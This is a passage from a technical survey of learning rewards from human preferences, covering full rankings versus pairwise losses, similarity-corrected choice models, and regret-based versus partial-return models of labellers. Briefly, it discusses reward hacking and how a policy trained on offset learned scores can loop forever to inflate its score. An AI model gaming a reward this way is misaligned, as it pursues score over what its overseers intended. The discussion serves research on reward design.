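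Splitting a ranking into pairs keeps the direction of every preference. It also doesn't bias the rewards if the Plackett-Luce model is correct, because each pair taken alone then follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. In the example, the three rankings that place A above B have a combined probability of 0.731, which matches the Bradley-Terry formula.

Splitting a ranking into pairs discards the connection between the pairs. If a labeller overrates A, the same error may make A beat both B and C, but the split loss counts those wins as two independent pieces of evidence.

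Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared learning rewards from full rankings with splitting each ranking into pairs. They assumed that rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, as when a developer trains only the last layer of a reward model. They proved that both methods converge to the true rewards, but that the full-ranking method has a smaller variance in large samples. In simulations with three features and between 10 and 500 rankings, the full-ranking method also had a smaller error, and its advantage was larger for rankings of nine than for rankings of four.

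Their variance formulas can also show how large the loss is. The table applies them to the simplest case, where all responses have equal rewards.

| Responses ranked | Pairs implied | Separate comparisons that carry the same information | Extra rankings needed if split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 4% |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 6% |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 14% |

A ranking of nine responses is worth about 12 separate comparisons, far fewer than the 36 pairs it implies. Splitting the ranking into pairs keeps most of that value, so a developer who has already collected rankings gains only modestly from using a loss computed on the full ranking. It matters more whether a labeller can rank nine responses in less time than 12 comparisons take. Zhu and colleagues considered only short rankings because people struggle to compare many items at once, and they cite advice to rank no more than seven.

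Full rankings also don't help with responses that the data barely covers. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four actions in which always taking the action with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons the learner has. They address this by lowering the estimated reward of poorly covered actions, and they note that the same problem exists with rankings.

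### Do longer rankings help?

Not every theoretical analysis shows the benefit one would expect from longer rankings. Zhu and colleagues proved an error bound for the full-ranking method that gets worse as rankings grow longer, although they think the bound probably overstates the effect of length. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, proved a bound that improves with length. Their algorithm selects the responses the labeller ranks, favouring sets whose estimated rewards are most uncertain. For a given number of rankings, the main term in their bound on lost reward is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses per ranking, so moving from two responses to eight halves it.

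The experiments tested the algorithm on an artificial problem with 100 possible actions and on two real sets of questions and answers, with another reward model simulating the labeller. Longer rankings gave better results in all three. However, each ranking counted as one round whatever its length, so the experiments don't show how much labelling time longer rankings would save.

In the artificial problem, splitting rankings into pairs did slightly better than using them whole. With five responses per ranking, the final policy fell short of the best one by 0.02 with pairs and by 0.04 with full rankings. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to their method of choosing responses, which needs an approximation for full rankings but not for pairs, so the result doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues. When they chose the responses at random, the shortfalls were almost equal, at 0.07 and 0.08.

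All of these results assume that the Plackett-Luce model is correct, and *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) shows how much can depend on that assumption. Under the model, each item in a ranking has its own error, so comparisons that share no items are independent. A learner that needs several comparisons of the same two clips could therefore rank five copies of each and get five independent comparisons from one query. In theory, this reduces the number of queries roughly in proportion to the length of the ranking.

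But people don't rank this way. If the better clip leads by a reward of 1, the model predicts that five such comparisons will all agree only 21% of the time. A real labeller would notice the copies and put all five of one clip above all five of the other, which amounts to one judgement. For this reason, Wang and colleagues warn that the saving may be an artefact of the model. Ordinary rankings could have a milder version of the problem, since a labeller who misreads the prompt will make related errors about every response in the list.

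### The duplicate problem

Copies distort the predicted choice probabilities even when nobody adds them on purpose. Luce's rule requires the odds between A and B to stay the same whatever else is available, a property economists call independence from irrelevant alternatives. Adding a copy of B to an even choice between A and B therefore cuts A's share from 1/2 to 1/3. This happens because the copy gets its own Gumbel error, which gives B two chances to look like the best option.

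Suppose people choose among A, B and a copy of B, and adding the copy doesn't change how often they pick A. They pick A 50% of the time, and B and its copy 25% each. A Boltzmann model fitted to these choices gives A a reward 0.69 higher than B's. It therefore predicts that people offered only A and B will pick A 67% of the time, when the true figure is 50%.

Full rankings create an error in the opposite direction. If half the labellers rank A above both copies of B and the other half rank it below both, the best Plackett-Luce fit gives A a reward 0.25 lower than B's and predicts that A beats each copy 44% of the time. Splitting the same rankings into pairs, known as rank-breaking, gives the right answer, because A wins exactly half of its comparisons with each copy. Rank-breaking is less efficient when the Plackett-Luce model holds, but safer in this case, where it doesn't. Near-copies are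 likely in RLHF, because the responses to a prompt often come from the same language model.

Andreea Bobu and colleagues proposed a choice model that corrects for similarity in *LESS is More* (2020). They were studying robots that learn from human movements, where the problem is severe because any path has countless near-copies. Their model divides each option's Boltzmann weight by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

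$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{\exp(\beta r_i)/d_i}{\sum_{j \in S}\exp(\beta r_j)/d_j}, \qquad d_i = \sum_{k \in S} s(i,k).$$

Here $s(i,k)$ is the similarity of two options, which is 1 for identical options and near 0 for very different ones. In the duplicate example, $d$ is 1 for A and 2 for each copy of B, so the weights are in the ratio 1 to 1/2 to 1/2. A keeps its half and the copies share the rest. If B and its near-copy have a similarity of 0.5, A gets 43%.

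In a user study, Bobu and colleagues found that this model explained people's choices better than the Boltzmann model did. They also inferred rewards more accurately with it in small simulated problems, and applied it to a robot arm that learned from human demonstrations.

The developer has to decide what counts as similar, though. Two chatbot answers might contain the same facts in very different tones, and the right measure depends on what the labeller cares about. The correction also makes no difference to a system that trains on pairs. With two options, $d$ is $1 + s(A,B)$ for both, so it cancels and leaves the Bradley-Terry formula.

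### Rankings in practice

*Beyond Pairwise* argues that splitting rankings into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, discards information. It instead trains the policy directly on rankings or on the labeller's single best choice, and its framework works with choice models other than Plackett-Luce. Even developers who train on pairs have a reason to keep the original rankings, because they may need them to detect annotator types.

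The Starling reward models did use the full ranking. *Starling-RM-34B*, by Zhu, Frick and colleagues, describes a model with 34 billion parameters, trained with the full-ranking loss that Zhu, Jordan and Jiao had analysed. The training dataset, Nectar, has seven responses per prompt. GPT-4 provided the preferences, which avoided human fatigue but probably also passed on GPT-4's bias towards long answers to the reward model.

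The model chose the better response 76.7% of the time on average across tests of human preference, truthfulness and safety, compared with 73.8% for an earlier Starling model with 7 billion parameters. Lambert lists both as trained with the full-ranking loss, so the improvement can't be evidence for that loss. A fair test would compare the same model trained on full rankings and on those rankings split into pairs.

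DPO also has a ranking version, which calculates each response's implied reward from the policy and puts those rewards into the Plackett-Luce formula. *LiPO* (2024) notes that the original DPO paper covers this version only briefly and that nearly all popular methods still use pairs. It argues for rankings partly because a labeller reads the prompt only once for the whole list.

A developer can also build a ranking from pairwise questions. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* keeps a sorted list of clips and places each new clip by binary search. The labeller first compares the new clip with the middle clip in the list, then with the middle clip of the half where it belongs, and so on. With 15 clips in the list, four answers are enough to place another, which gives 15 new pairs for training. But one wrong answer early in the search can put a clip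 on the wrong side of half the list.

### A direct comparison on robot tasks

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) reports the kind of controlled test that Starling lacked, though with an AI model as the labeller. A simulated robot arm learned to open a drawer, close a door and press a button. In each of 182 training rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked four groups of images by how close the robot was to finishing the task. The reward model learned either from the full rankings or from the pairs they implied. The table gives the average success rate over five runs.

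| Images per group | Training loss | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Full ranking | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| 3 | Split into pairs | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| 4 | Full ranking | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| 4 | Split into pairs | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| 5 | Full ranking | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| 5 | Split into pairs | 89% | 47% | 7% |
| 2 | Ordinary pairs | 89% | 39% | 38% |

The full loss succeeded 52% of the time and the split loss 54%, averaged over the tasks and the three ranking sizes. Only the difference on the button task with five images looked significant, and it was no longer significant after correcting for the nine comparisons ($p = 0.405$). Individual runs varied so much that a moderate advantage for either loss could have gone unnoticed. On the door task, for example, the split loss with five images succeeded every time in two runs and never in another.

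Ordinary pairs did about as well as rankings when both used the same number of groups per round, even though the labeller saw fewer images with pairs. One possible reason is that the prompt required a complete ranking even when the differences were subtle, which may have added noise.

The choice of images seemed to matter more than the loss. In a small follow-up on the drawer task, the labeller ranked only one group of three images per round. Success averaged 27% over three runs when Katkuri and colleagues picked the images at random, and 93% when they picked images from different stages of the task.

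### Ranking comparisons by strength

A ranking of responses gives their order but doesn't directly show whether A beat B easily or narrowly. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) uses the Plackett-Luce model to recover this information by ranking the comparisons themselves, from the strongest preference to the weakest. Signs of a strong preference include a quick decision or agreement among several labellers.

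Because some people work faster than others, the method can rank each annotator's comparisons separately. It treats the reward gap in each comparison as an item to rank and adds an item with a fixed value of 0 at the bottom. Suppose someone strongly prefers A to B and slightly prefers C to D, and the model's reward gaps for these pairs are 2 and 1. The probability of this ranking is again $0.665 \times 0.731 \approx 0.49$. The fixed item pushes the model to give the preferred response the higher reward, and the order of the other items pushes it to give stronger preferences larger gaps. With only one comparison in the list, the loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

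In tests with simulated choices and response times, the method matched Bradley-Terry using 61% to 83% of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues then tried it on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers, with four labels for each pair. They trained each version 30 times. Ranking by agreement among the four labellers raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points. Asking people whether their preference was clear or slight raised it by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Response times didn't help, perhaps because the crowdworkers also had to explain their choices, which obscured how long the decision took.

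With the agreement signal, the method matched Bradley-Terry's score on RewardBench 2 using about 30% fewer pairs, but the signal requires several labels per pair. An ordinary Bradley-Terry loss could use those labels too, by treating a 3–1 vote as a 75% preference, so some of the gain may come from the extra votes rather than the ranking. Kaufmann and colleagues also trained policies on four simulated control tasks, using the true difference in reward as the measure of strength. The policies generally improved, but with five runs per setting, the gains were often within the margin of error.

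## Do people judge behaviour by its rewards or by the quality of its decisions?

Neither pairwise choices nor rankings show what a labeller is comparing. Most systems that use clips of behaviour are built on the assumption that people favour the clip with the larger partial return, the sum of its rewards. Knox and colleagues argue that people respond to the quality of the decisions instead. They tested this by asking people to compare routes taken by a delivery van.

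Two clips of a fast car illustrate the difference between judging behaviour by its rewards and by the quality of its decisions. In one, the car heads for a brick wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car avoids a crash but scrapes the wall. The scrape lowers the second clip's total reward, while the first clip ends before the crash can lower its own, so the first clip has the higher total. Most people would presumably prefer the second.

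### Values, advantages and regret

Researchers call such a clip a segment. It consists of states, such as the car's position and speed, and the action that follows each state. Judging the actions requires some measure of what else was possible.

The value of a state, $V^*(s)$, is the total reward to expect from that state onwards if every later decision is the best one available. The action value, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the total to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and deciding optimally from then on. The difference between them is the advantage of the action:

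$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s).$$

The best action has an advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative one, so the advantage measures what a decision costs.

Suppose a robot on an open grid gets a reward of −1 for every step, and the task ends when it reaches a goal five steps away. Its starting state has a value of −5. If it steps away from the goal, it gets −1 and is then six steps away, so the action value is −7. The advantage is −2 because the robot has wasted one step and needs another to undo it.

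The regret of a segment is the total cost of its decisions. If every action has a predictable result, Knox and colleagues define it as

$$\text{regret}_d(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big).$$

This is the best total possible at the start, minus the best total still possible at the end, including the rewards collected on the way. The table compares two steps towards the goal with two steps away from it.

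| | Two steps towards the goal | Two steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| Value of the starting state | −5 | −5 |
| Value of the final state | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

The regret preference model keeps the logistic curve and puts the difference in regret into it:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1)\big),$$

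where the $\sigma$ outside the brackets is the logistic function and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the segments. The partial-return model predicts that people choose the segment towards the goal with probability 0.50, and the regret model predicts 0.98. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, use a similar pair of segments, also with regrets of 0 and 4.

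The formula needs a correction when chance is involved. Take a lottery ticket that costs 1 and pays 100 with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Not buying is worth 0, and buying is worth −0.9 on average. If the ticket wins, the formula gives the purchase a regret of −99, as if it had been a brilliant decision. Knox and colleagues remove the effect of luck by comparing each action with the best one before its result is known:

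$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t).$$

The purchase now has a regret of 0.9 whether the ticket wins or loses. The two formulas give the same number when outcomes don't depend on chance.

Partial return and regret also agree when both segments start in the same state, involve no randomness and run until the task ends. The starting values then cancel and the final values are 0, which leaves only the rewards. Two complete replies to the same prompt meet these conditions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, note that the choice of model therefore makes little difference in most language-model training.

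*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this special case to avoid the problem by comparing whole runs instead of short segments. Its simulated labels can then follow the sum of rewards without contradicting the findings about people. But a preference between two long runs gives little information about which moments determined it.

### What unlimited labels would reveal

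Knox and colleagues also ask which model would make labels more informative if people followed it exactly. They call a preference model identifiable if unlimited labels, covering every pair of segments of a given length, are enough to determine the optimal policies. Their analysis includes an unknown discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once per step of delay.

The regret model is provably identifiable. Suppose that labels follow regret and a learner finds the reward function and discount factor that fit them best. With unlimited labels, the fitted model must match the true preference probability for every pair of segments. The segment with lower regret is preferred more than half of the time, so these probabilities rank all the segments by regret. The top segments have zero regret, which happens only if every action in them is optimal. Together, they contain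 every optimal action in every state and no others. The true and fitted reward functions therefore have the same optimal actions, and so the same optimal policies.

The proof works for the logistic curve and any other curve that favours lower regret and gives a probability of 0.50 when regrets are equal, even one that describes people who never make mistakes. However, the theorem covers only the environment in which the labelled behaviour took place. Two reward functions can have the same best actions on one map and different ones on another.

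Partial return does not have this guarantee, and Knox and colleagues prove that it can fail in three situations. One is when people always choose the segment with the larger sum of rewards. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0, while a risky one is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10. With a prize of 11, the risky action averages 0.5 and is the better choice, but with a prize of 9 it averages −0.5 and is the worse one. In both cases, people who compare sums prefer winning to the safe result and the safe result to losing. Their labels are therefore identical, and no learner could tell from them which action is best.

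Labels based on regret change with the size of the prize. With a prize of 11, people who judge by regret prefer the risky action even when it loses, because it was the right decision. With a prize of 9, they prefer the safe action even when the gamble wins.

Noise can solve this problem for partial return, because people make mistakes less often when the gap in return is larger. Under the logistic curve, people choose the safe result over a prize of 11 about once in 60,000 comparisons, and over a prize of 9 about once in 8,000. Few developers could collect enough labels to measure that difference directly, and it would be informative only if people's mistakes followed the assumed curve very closely.

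This failure can also happen without chance. Suppose a robot can leave a room at once for a reward of −10, or take a two-step detour with a reward of −4 per step. The detour is better because its total reward is −8. If each detour step instead has a reward of −6, the total is −12 and the robot should leave at once. A labeller who compares single steps by reward prefers a detour step to the immediate exit in both cases, so the labels again don't reveal the better route.

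A different problem arises when the length of a task can vary, and noise doesn't solve it. Adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't affect comparisons between segments of equal length, but it can make the opposite behaviour optimal. If the robot on the grid gets a reward of 1 per step instead of −1, its best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Comparing equally long segments by partial return can't distinguish between these two reward functions.

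Knox and colleagues' partial remedy is to include segments in which the task ends early and to assume that the reward after the end is 0. This determines the constant, but it also assumes that labellers see no benefit in finishing early and moving on to something else.

The remaining failure occurs when segments are only one step long. Suppose one action earns 1 now and another earns 2 on the next step. Waiting is better with a discount factor of 0.9, which makes the delayed reward worth 1.8, but worse with a factor of 0.4, which makes it worth 0.8. A labeller who compares immediate rewards gives the same answers in both cases. Knox and colleagues (2023) argue that this matters for chatbots, because treating every reply in a long conversation as a separate decision amounts to setting the discount factor to 0.

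### The delivery-van experiment

These theorems describe what could be learned from people's labels but not how people choose them, so Knox and colleagues built a game to find out. In the game, a van drives across a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination gives a reward of 50 and hitting a sheep gives −50, and either event ends the game. Each move gives −1 on ordinary road and −2 on brick. Some squares contain a coin worth 1, which the van can collect repeatedly, or a roadblock worth −1. Driving into a house wastes a move.

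The researchers taught these rewards to workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They presented the rewards as dollar amounts, let the workers drive the van on practice maps and then had them play two games on the study's map. Each worker next compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, most of them three moves long. Workers could answer "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell", and the analysis excluded the "can't tell" answers.

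Knox and colleagues removed 58 of the 143 participants for scoring poorly on a test of the rules. They removed another 35 for preferring, at least once, a segment in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. This left 50 people and 1,812 preferences. Both models predict a strong preference against hitting a sheep, so the filter didn't obviously favour the regret model. But it did select people who understood the game, and they are probably better than most labellers at recognising a good decision.

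The researchers knew the true rewards, so they could calculate each segment's partial return and regret and test which predicted the labels better. They fitted only the scale of the rewards, using nine tenths of the labels at a time, and measured the loss on the remaining tenth.

| Model | Average loss on held-out labels |
|---|---|
| Always predicts 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |
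| Fitted mixture of start value, partial return and end value | 0.55 |

The regret model did better, but neither model predicted individual choices well. A loss of 0.62 means the model typically gave the observed answer a probability of 54%, and a loss of 0.57 means about 56%. The losses are high partly because no model can score below 0.69 on a "same" answer, which counts as half a preference for each segment. Allowing for a fixed chance of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017, didn't improve any of the models.

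The fitted mixture shows more clearly what people responded to, because it gives separate weights to the value of the starting state, the partial return and the value of the final state. These weights would be 0, 1 and 0 if people judged only by partial return, and −1, 1 and 1 if they judged by regret. The fitted weights, scaled so that the largest is 1, were −0.53, 1 and 0.94. People therefore gave the van's final position almost as much weight as the rewards along the way, but gave its starting position only about half the weight that regret requires.

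A separate test supports the same conclusion. Knox and colleagues grouped pairs with the same difference in partial return and found that the change in state value still predicted people's answers, with rank correlations of at least 0.3 in the two groups large enough to test.

The experiment is limited because the workers had just learned the reward function. The researchers needed this to calculate regret, but a labeller who compares real robots has private goals and may not know what the robot can do. The task was also small, with only six numbers in its reward function. However, Knox and colleagues designed the map so that the best route would be hard to see from most squares. Regret predicted the answers better even though its assumption that people recognise optimal behaviour was partly false.

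### Do better predictions lead to better policies?

Predicting labels better is useful mainly if it leads to better behaviour. Knox and colleagues therefore fitted a reward function to the human labels under each model, computed the best policy for it and scored that policy with the true rewards. On their scale, a van that moves at random scores 0, a perfect score is 1, and anything above 0.9 counts as near-optimal.

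With training sets of about 18 to 90 labels, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often than the other model. With about 180 labels or more, both models always produced near-optimal policies, although the regret model's average score was still slightly higher in almost every case. On this simple task, the regret model's main benefit was that it needed fewer labels.

But this comparison includes extra labels that the researchers collected to help the partial-return model. Their first round produced 1,437 preferences, in which both segments of a pair always had the same number of moves before the game ended. Trained on this round alone, the partial-return model scored −12.7, far worse than moving at random, while the regret model scored 0.999. Training on all the labels except the pairs with segments that ended early gave the same two scores. The theory predicts this problem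 with constants, because without such pairs the labels don't show whether an extra move costs or earns money.

So partial return worked well once the dataset contained the right comparisons. A developer who knows about the problem can add those comparisons or make every run the same length, which was already common practice. Without knowing about it, a developer could get a very bad policy from labels that seem reasonable.

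Knox and colleagues also tested the learned reward functions on 100 other maps with the same true rewards. The two models did about equally well with the largest training sets. With roughly 90 or 360 labels, the partial return model failed to reach near-optimal performance about twice as often as the regret model.

In another experiment, the researchers generated 100 maps with different sizes, obstacles and rewards, and used simulated labellers instead of people. Each model learned from labels that followed its own assumption exactly. The table shows the number of maps on which each model led to a near-optimal policy.

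| Labels per map | Regret | Partial return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 41 |
| 30 | 83 | 73 |
| 300 | 97 | 86 |
| 3,000 | 96 | 91 |

The regret model did better at every size tested, with or without noise in the labels. This shows that regret-based labels carry more usable information in tasks like these, but it can't show which model describes people, because each model was given labels that matched its assumptions. The advantage mostly disappeared when segments were 20 moves long, probably because a long segment contains more of the consequences of its decisions.

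The difference between regret and partial return was larger on maps where some squares led to a random win or loss. Regret always produced a near-optimal policy on these maps. Partial return failed on all ten maps when a win was worth 1,000 and a loss −50, because a sum of rewards doesn't reflect how often the gamble succeeds.

The least favourable result for regret came from fitting each model to labels that followed the other. Partial return did better on regret labels than regret did on partial return labels, so a wrong assumption seems to harm the regret model more. Knox and colleagues don't consider this worrying, because their human data fit regret better. It would matter more for a developer whose labellers behaved differently.

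### Do other studies agree?

The closest thing to a replication comes from some of the same researchers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues studied whether instructions and training could make people follow a chosen preference model. Their control groups received no such guidance, and all but one of these groups answered the question "Which path do you prefer?", so their answers are evidence of how people judge by default.

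In two control groups on the van task, with ten and nine people, regret correctly predicted 69% and 70% of preferences, while partial return predicted 54% and 55%. In another control group, ten people judged a spaceship on a different grid with different rewards. Regret correctly predicted 73% of their preferences and partial return 60%. The training for the van groups had displayed and explained the score so far, which is the partial return, so if anything it had drawn attention to partial return.

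In the remaining control group, which answered the question "Which shows better behavior?", the figures were 56% for regret and 49% for partial return. This group's data appears to be mostly the original dataset, since both contain about 1,800 preferences from 50 people on Mechanical Turk, so it shouldn't count as a separate replication. The lower percentages make sense because the original study deliberately included many pairs on which the models disagree.

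The new groups are small, and the researchers again excluded many participants, removing 9 of 19 people from one van group and 11 of 20 from the other. All of the groups also judged simple grids after learning the rewards. The results make it less likely that the original finding was a fluke of one map, but they don't show that it holds for robots or for labellers with unknown goals.

Participants' opinions are consistent with this. In one part of the study, people taught to judge behaviour by the score so far rated their agreement with that rule at 4.2 out of 7 on average. Those taught to judge by the highest final score still possible rated their agreement with that rule at 6.3.

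The result was less clear when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added chance to the game, so that a van entering a tunnel came out of another tunnel at random. They compared true regret, which ignores luck, with a measure based on where the van ended up. This second measure is the earlier formula for predictable results with its sign reversed. It predicted 68% of the control group's preferences, and regret predicted 66%. With only ten people, this is effectively a tie, so it remains unclear whether people forgive a good decision that turns out badly.

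*Residual Reward Models* (2025) offers some evidence from training simulated robots. Five volunteers compared segments while the screen displayed each segment's total reward. In one kind of comparison, most still preferred the segment with the lower total, because a movement can score well and look clumsy or indirect. This counts against partial return but doesn't test regret, because the volunteers may have been judging the robot's decisions or may have cared about something the reward function left out, such as smooth movement.

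### When the labeller misunderstands the task

The regret model also assumes that people know how the world works, because to recognise a bad decision, a labeller has to know what would have happened after a better one. But many developers want learned policies because people don't know the best way to do the task, so labellers may lack this knowledge.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) shows how a labeller's false belief can mislead a learner that uses regret. A robot has to reach a treasure on its right, and each step has a reward of −1. In one segment the robot moves one step to the left edge of the grid, and in the other it moves two steps towards the treasure. A labeller who wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right may prefer the first segment. If the learner assumes that the labeller knows the map, it may explain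 this preference by inferring a large reward at the left edge, although the labeller wanted only the treasure.

Their alternative adds the labeller's own estimate of the future to the rewards already collected:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t r_t + V(s_{\text{end}}).$$

This is called the bootstrapped return, and $V$ doesn't have to be the true value of the final state. The learner estimates $V$ and the reward as separate functions from the same comparisons, then discards $V$ and trains the policy on the learned rewards. In chess, for example, a labeller may prefer a sequence of moves that captures the queen. The learner can attribute this preference to the labeller's belief that the capture helps win the game, without treating queens as valuable in themselves.

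Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under certain consistency conditions, the learned reward function matches the labeller's goals even if the labeller's beliefs are false. They also analyse learners that assume the wrong model. If people compare partial returns, a learner that assumes bootstrapped return still recovers their goals, because it can set every future value to 0, but a learner that assumes regret may not. If people judge by regret, all three models work when people's beliefs are correct, but none is guaranteed to when those beliefs are false.

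They tested the method on a grid of 25 squares with two simulated labellers who shared a goal, one of whom wrongly believed the robot could pass through walls. The learner recovered the same reward function from both. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than eight times as many as in the van study. Learning was faster when both segments ended on the same square, because the labeller's estimate of the future then cancels out.

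No experiment with people has compared this model directly with regret on false beliefs, and the existing data can't settle which is more accurate. The new control groups on the van task compared segments that began on the same square, where regret and bootstrapped return predict the same preferences if the labeller's estimates are correct and outcomes are deterministic. The original van study included different starting squares, but its fitted weight for the starting state was −0.53, about halfway between the −1 used by regret and the 0 used by bootstrapped return. Knox and colleagues also learned rewards from the human labels with a model that ignored the starting state and used true values for the final state, and it did no better than regret.

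*SP3O* (2026) proposes a weaker assumption, that labellers understand how the policy they are watching is likely to continue, but not necessarily what the best possible policy would do. This seems easier for someone who has just watched a robot move, though it makes a label's meaning depend on which policy produced the segment.

Evaluators' expectations about the future may also matter when language models solve problems in several steps. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that evaluators often favour unfinished reasoning because they expect it to lead to a good answer, even if it hasn't earned any reward yet. If so, partial return can mispredict which of two half-finished solutions people prefer, even though it ranks two complete replies the same way regret does.

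## Can regret-based learning be made practical?

Fitting a reward model takes little computation if people judge behaviour by partial return. The learner adds up its predicted rewards in each segment, compares the sums with the label and adjusts the rewards. Regret measures how far a segment's decisions fall short of optimal ones, which depend on the reward function the learner is still trying to find. Each adjustment to the rewards can change the best route from every state, so the learner seems to need to solve a new planning problem thousands of times. Most workarounds avoid learning a reward function.

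### Preparing the values in advance

In the delivery-van study, Knox and colleagues kept the reward function but did the planning beforehand. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as moves made and coins collected, and prepared a set of policies. For each policy, they calculated successor features, the expected total of each feature from a given state onwards. For any such reward function, multiplying these totals by its weights and adding the results gives the policy's value.

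Suppose one stored policy reaches the destination in five moves without collecting a coin, and another takes eight moves and collects four coins. If each move has a reward of −1 and each coin a reward of 1, the routes are worth −5 and −4, leaving out the reward for arriving. If the learner lowers the reward for a coin to 0.5, the second route's value falls to −6. The learner uses the larger of the two values as its estimate of the best possible value, so the estimate moves from −4 to −5 without any new planning. The actual algorithm replaces this maximum with a weighted average that favours larger values, because a smooth formula is easier to train with.

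The estimate can be too low. If the best route takes six moves and collects three coins, it is worth −3 under the first set of rewards, but the learner misses that value unless a stored policy follows the route. Knox and colleagues built their set of policies by generating random reward functions and solving the planning problem for each. This worked for the van game, which has a short list of features. A robot that sees through a camera has no such list, and few policies for random rewards would do anything useful. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, call the earlier regret-based algorithms brittle and note that researchers had tested them only in simple grid worlds.

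### Mistaking advantage for reward

In 2023, Knox and colleagues asked what happens if people label by regret but the developer uses the standard method anyway. That method gives each action a number $g(s,a)$ and fits

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\sigma_1} g(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{\sigma_2} g(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

The formula does not require $g$ to be a reward, although the developer calls it one. If people compare segments by the sum of their advantages, the best-fitting $g$ is the optimal advantage $A^*$. On the open grid where every step has a reward of −1, the learner would assign a reward of 0 to a step towards the goal and −2 to a step away.

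If the advantages are exact, this mistake doesn't change which policies are best. The highest possible score in every state is 0, so the highest possible total is also 0, and a policy achieves it only by choosing an optimal action every time. The discount factor stops mattering because the best possible future total is 0 from every state. Learning also gets easier because each action's score shows immediately whether it was a good choice. Knox and colleagues confirmed that a standard reinforcement learning algorithm needed less experience with learned advantages than with the true rewards. But the developer could have skipped this training and used a greedy policy, which picks the highest-scoring action in each state.

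With limited data, the learned scores are only approximate, and equal-length comparisons still can't detect an added constant. Suppose the learned scores are all 1.5 too high. A greedy policy behaves as before, but bumping into a wall, which wastes one step and has an advantage of −1, now scores 0.5. A policy trained to maximise its total score will bump into the wall forever, because reaching the goal would end the task and stop the score from growing. If the scores are too low, the policy may rush to end a task it should continue.

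Knox and colleagues compared greedy policies with policies that used the learned advantages as rewards. They used simulated regret labels on 90 small grids and varied the amount of data, the segment length and the noise. The two approaches performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which would do better from whether the policy could gain by looping and whether the best behaviour ended the task. In the other two, both policies were close to optimal.

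The earlier remedy of including segments that run past the end of the task moved the best score in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. Knox and colleagues still warn that the standard method often creates an arbitrary bias towards ending tasks or prolonging them.

These results may explain why partial return works well in practice despite predicting people's choices poorly. A developer can assume the wrong preference model, misinterpret what the system learned and still get a good policy. This is more likely when every run has the same length, because adding a constant to the reward at each step then doesn't change which policy is best.

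Knox and colleagues apply the same reasoning to chatbots. Treating each reply as a separate task is hard to justify if the learned score is a reward, because a clarifying question earns little by itself but can lead to a much better answer later. If the score is an advantage, it already includes the reply's effect on later turns, so choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct. Both interpretations use the same code. The argument makes the standard method more coherent, but it doesn't show that labellers consider later turns when they compare replies. A developer who wants a true reward function for whole conversations would still need a way to calculate regret while the rewards are changing.

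### Learning the policy directly

If the labels reveal advantages, a learner could fit those and skip the reward function. The difficulty is that a network's scores may not be the optimal advantages of any reward function. Hejna and colleagues solve this with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied. If $\alpha$ is the strength of the bonus, the value of a state becomes

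$$V^*(s) = \alpha \log \sum_a \exp\big(Q^*(s,a)/\alpha\big),$$

and the best policy chooses each action with probability

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \exp\left(\frac{Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)}{\alpha}\right) = \exp\left(\frac{A^*(s,a)}{\alpha}\right).$$

This is the Boltzmann formula again, now describing the policy instead of the labeller. Taking logarithms gives $A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$. For example, if $\alpha$ is 1 and two actions have values of 0 and −2, the state's value is 0.13. The advantages are then −0.13 and −2.13, so the policy chooses the actions with probabilities 0.88 and 0.12.

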